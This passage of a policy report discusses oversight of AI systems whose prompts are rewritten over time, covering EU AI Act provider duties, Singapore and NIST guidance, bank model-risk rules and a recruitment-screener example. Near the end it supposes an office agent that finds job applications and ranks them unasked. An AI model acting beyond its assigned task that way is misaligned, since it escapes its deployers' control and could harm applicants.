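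Even a well-made plan can miss effects on other systems. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery. Two others rely on that estimate, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set the threshold for alarms after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores no longer mean what they did when the other two systems were tested, so the alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it. A firm whose agents pass work to one another has the same problem, so it needs to test the whole chain after changing any prompt.

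### Guidance on agents in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can access, and to require human approval before important steps, such as irreversible actions. It also recommends testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The framework is voluntary, so an agent that rewrites its instructions doesn't trigger an official review. The organisation and the people it has named remain accountable for what the agent does.

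The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also works through voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 recommends plans for monitoring AI systems after release and for managing changes to them. In early 2026 NIST asked for public comments on the security of AI agents and began an initiative on standards for them, but neither step required anyone to seek approval.

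US banks have had more specific guidance on models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the document known as SR 11-7. It called for people independent of a model's developers to validate the model and any material changes to it. It also covered models bought from vendors. In April 2026, the regulators replaced it with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI.

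The bank has official guidance on changing a conventional credit-scoring formula, but not on a language model that rewrites the instructions for assessing the same loans. Other law still applies, including the duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is hard to meet if nobody knows which instructions the model was using. A bank should confirm its supervisor's current expectations. Whatever they are, a sensible minimum would be to independently validate any prompt change that could alter lending decisions.

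### A recruitment screener with a new prompt every month

A retailer might use an AI system to rank applicants for shop jobs, with an optimiser that rewrites the prompt each month to better match recruiters' decisions. From December 2027 this will be a high-risk use. Who is responsible for the new prompt depends on who changes it and whether the change stays within the plan. The last column covers changes that also affect compliance or the system's purpose.

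| Who changes the prompt | Planned change | Unplanned change |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, as part of its product | The vendor remains the provider, with no new assessment | The vendor assesses the system again |
| The retailer, in the vendor's product | The retailer remains a deployer | The retailer becomes the provider and has to assess the system |
| The retailer, in a screener it built on a general assistant | The retailer is already the provider, with no new assessment | The retailer assesses the system again |

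As the middle row shows, a retailer that thinks it is adjusting a setting may take on the legal duties of a manufacturer. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still supply technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give the retailer access for testing. The maker of a general assistant can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

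It is less clear who has made the change if the vendor supplies the optimiser but the retailer switches it on and gives it decisions made by the retailer's own recruiters. CERRE points out that the Act also does not seem to oblige a customer to tell the vendor about a modification. The vendor and retailer should therefore specify in their contract who owns the plan, who runs the tests and who tells whom about a new prompt.

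A workable plan might let the optimiser change how the prompt explains six fixed criteria, but not add a criterion, move the cut-off or read new kinds of data. Each new version would have to pass tests of its accuracy and its effect on different groups of applicants.

Those tests should compare the updated system with the version in the original assessment as well as last month's. If the plan allows one group's shortlisting rate to fall by one percentage point per update, twelve updates could take it from 30% to 18% without any of them breaking the limit. CERRE's periodic check would address this kind of gradual drift.

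Small employers will struggle to detect such effects from their own applicants. The retailer would need about 1,250 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shortlisting rates of 30% and 25%, using a two-sided 5% test. A vendor could pool results from many customers, or reduce noise by running the old and new prompts on the same stored applications.

Some monthly changes would go beyond any reasonable plan. If the retailer extends the screener to promotions for existing staff and adds their attendance records, it changes both the system's purpose and the data it uses. CERRE considers a similar case likely to be a substantial modification. One of its harder cases is using the same system for all the retailer's advertised jobs, not just entry-level ones.

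### An internal coding loop

A loop that repairs unreliable tests in a company's own software, like Zarar's, isn't on the EU's high-risk list, so it can rewrite its notes every night without a conformity assessment. Like every provider and deployer, the company must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendments don't require it to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Beyond that, oversight of the loop is mainly left to the company's own change control.

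But the classification depends on how the system is used, which can change without a new release. For example, the loop might record whose code causes the most failures. If a manager starts using that record to evaluate the programmers, the system is being used in employment, which is on the list of high-risk uses. The company may then have become the provider of a high-risk system without editing the prompt.

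An agent with wide access could make such a move on its own. Asked to clear a backlog of office tasks, it might find a folder of job applications and rank them. The Act treats whoever changes a system's intended purpose as its provider, but here nobody decided to change it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to classify the system but leaves open CERRE's question of how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the firm using it. The company can avoid the question by denying the coding agent access to personnel files.
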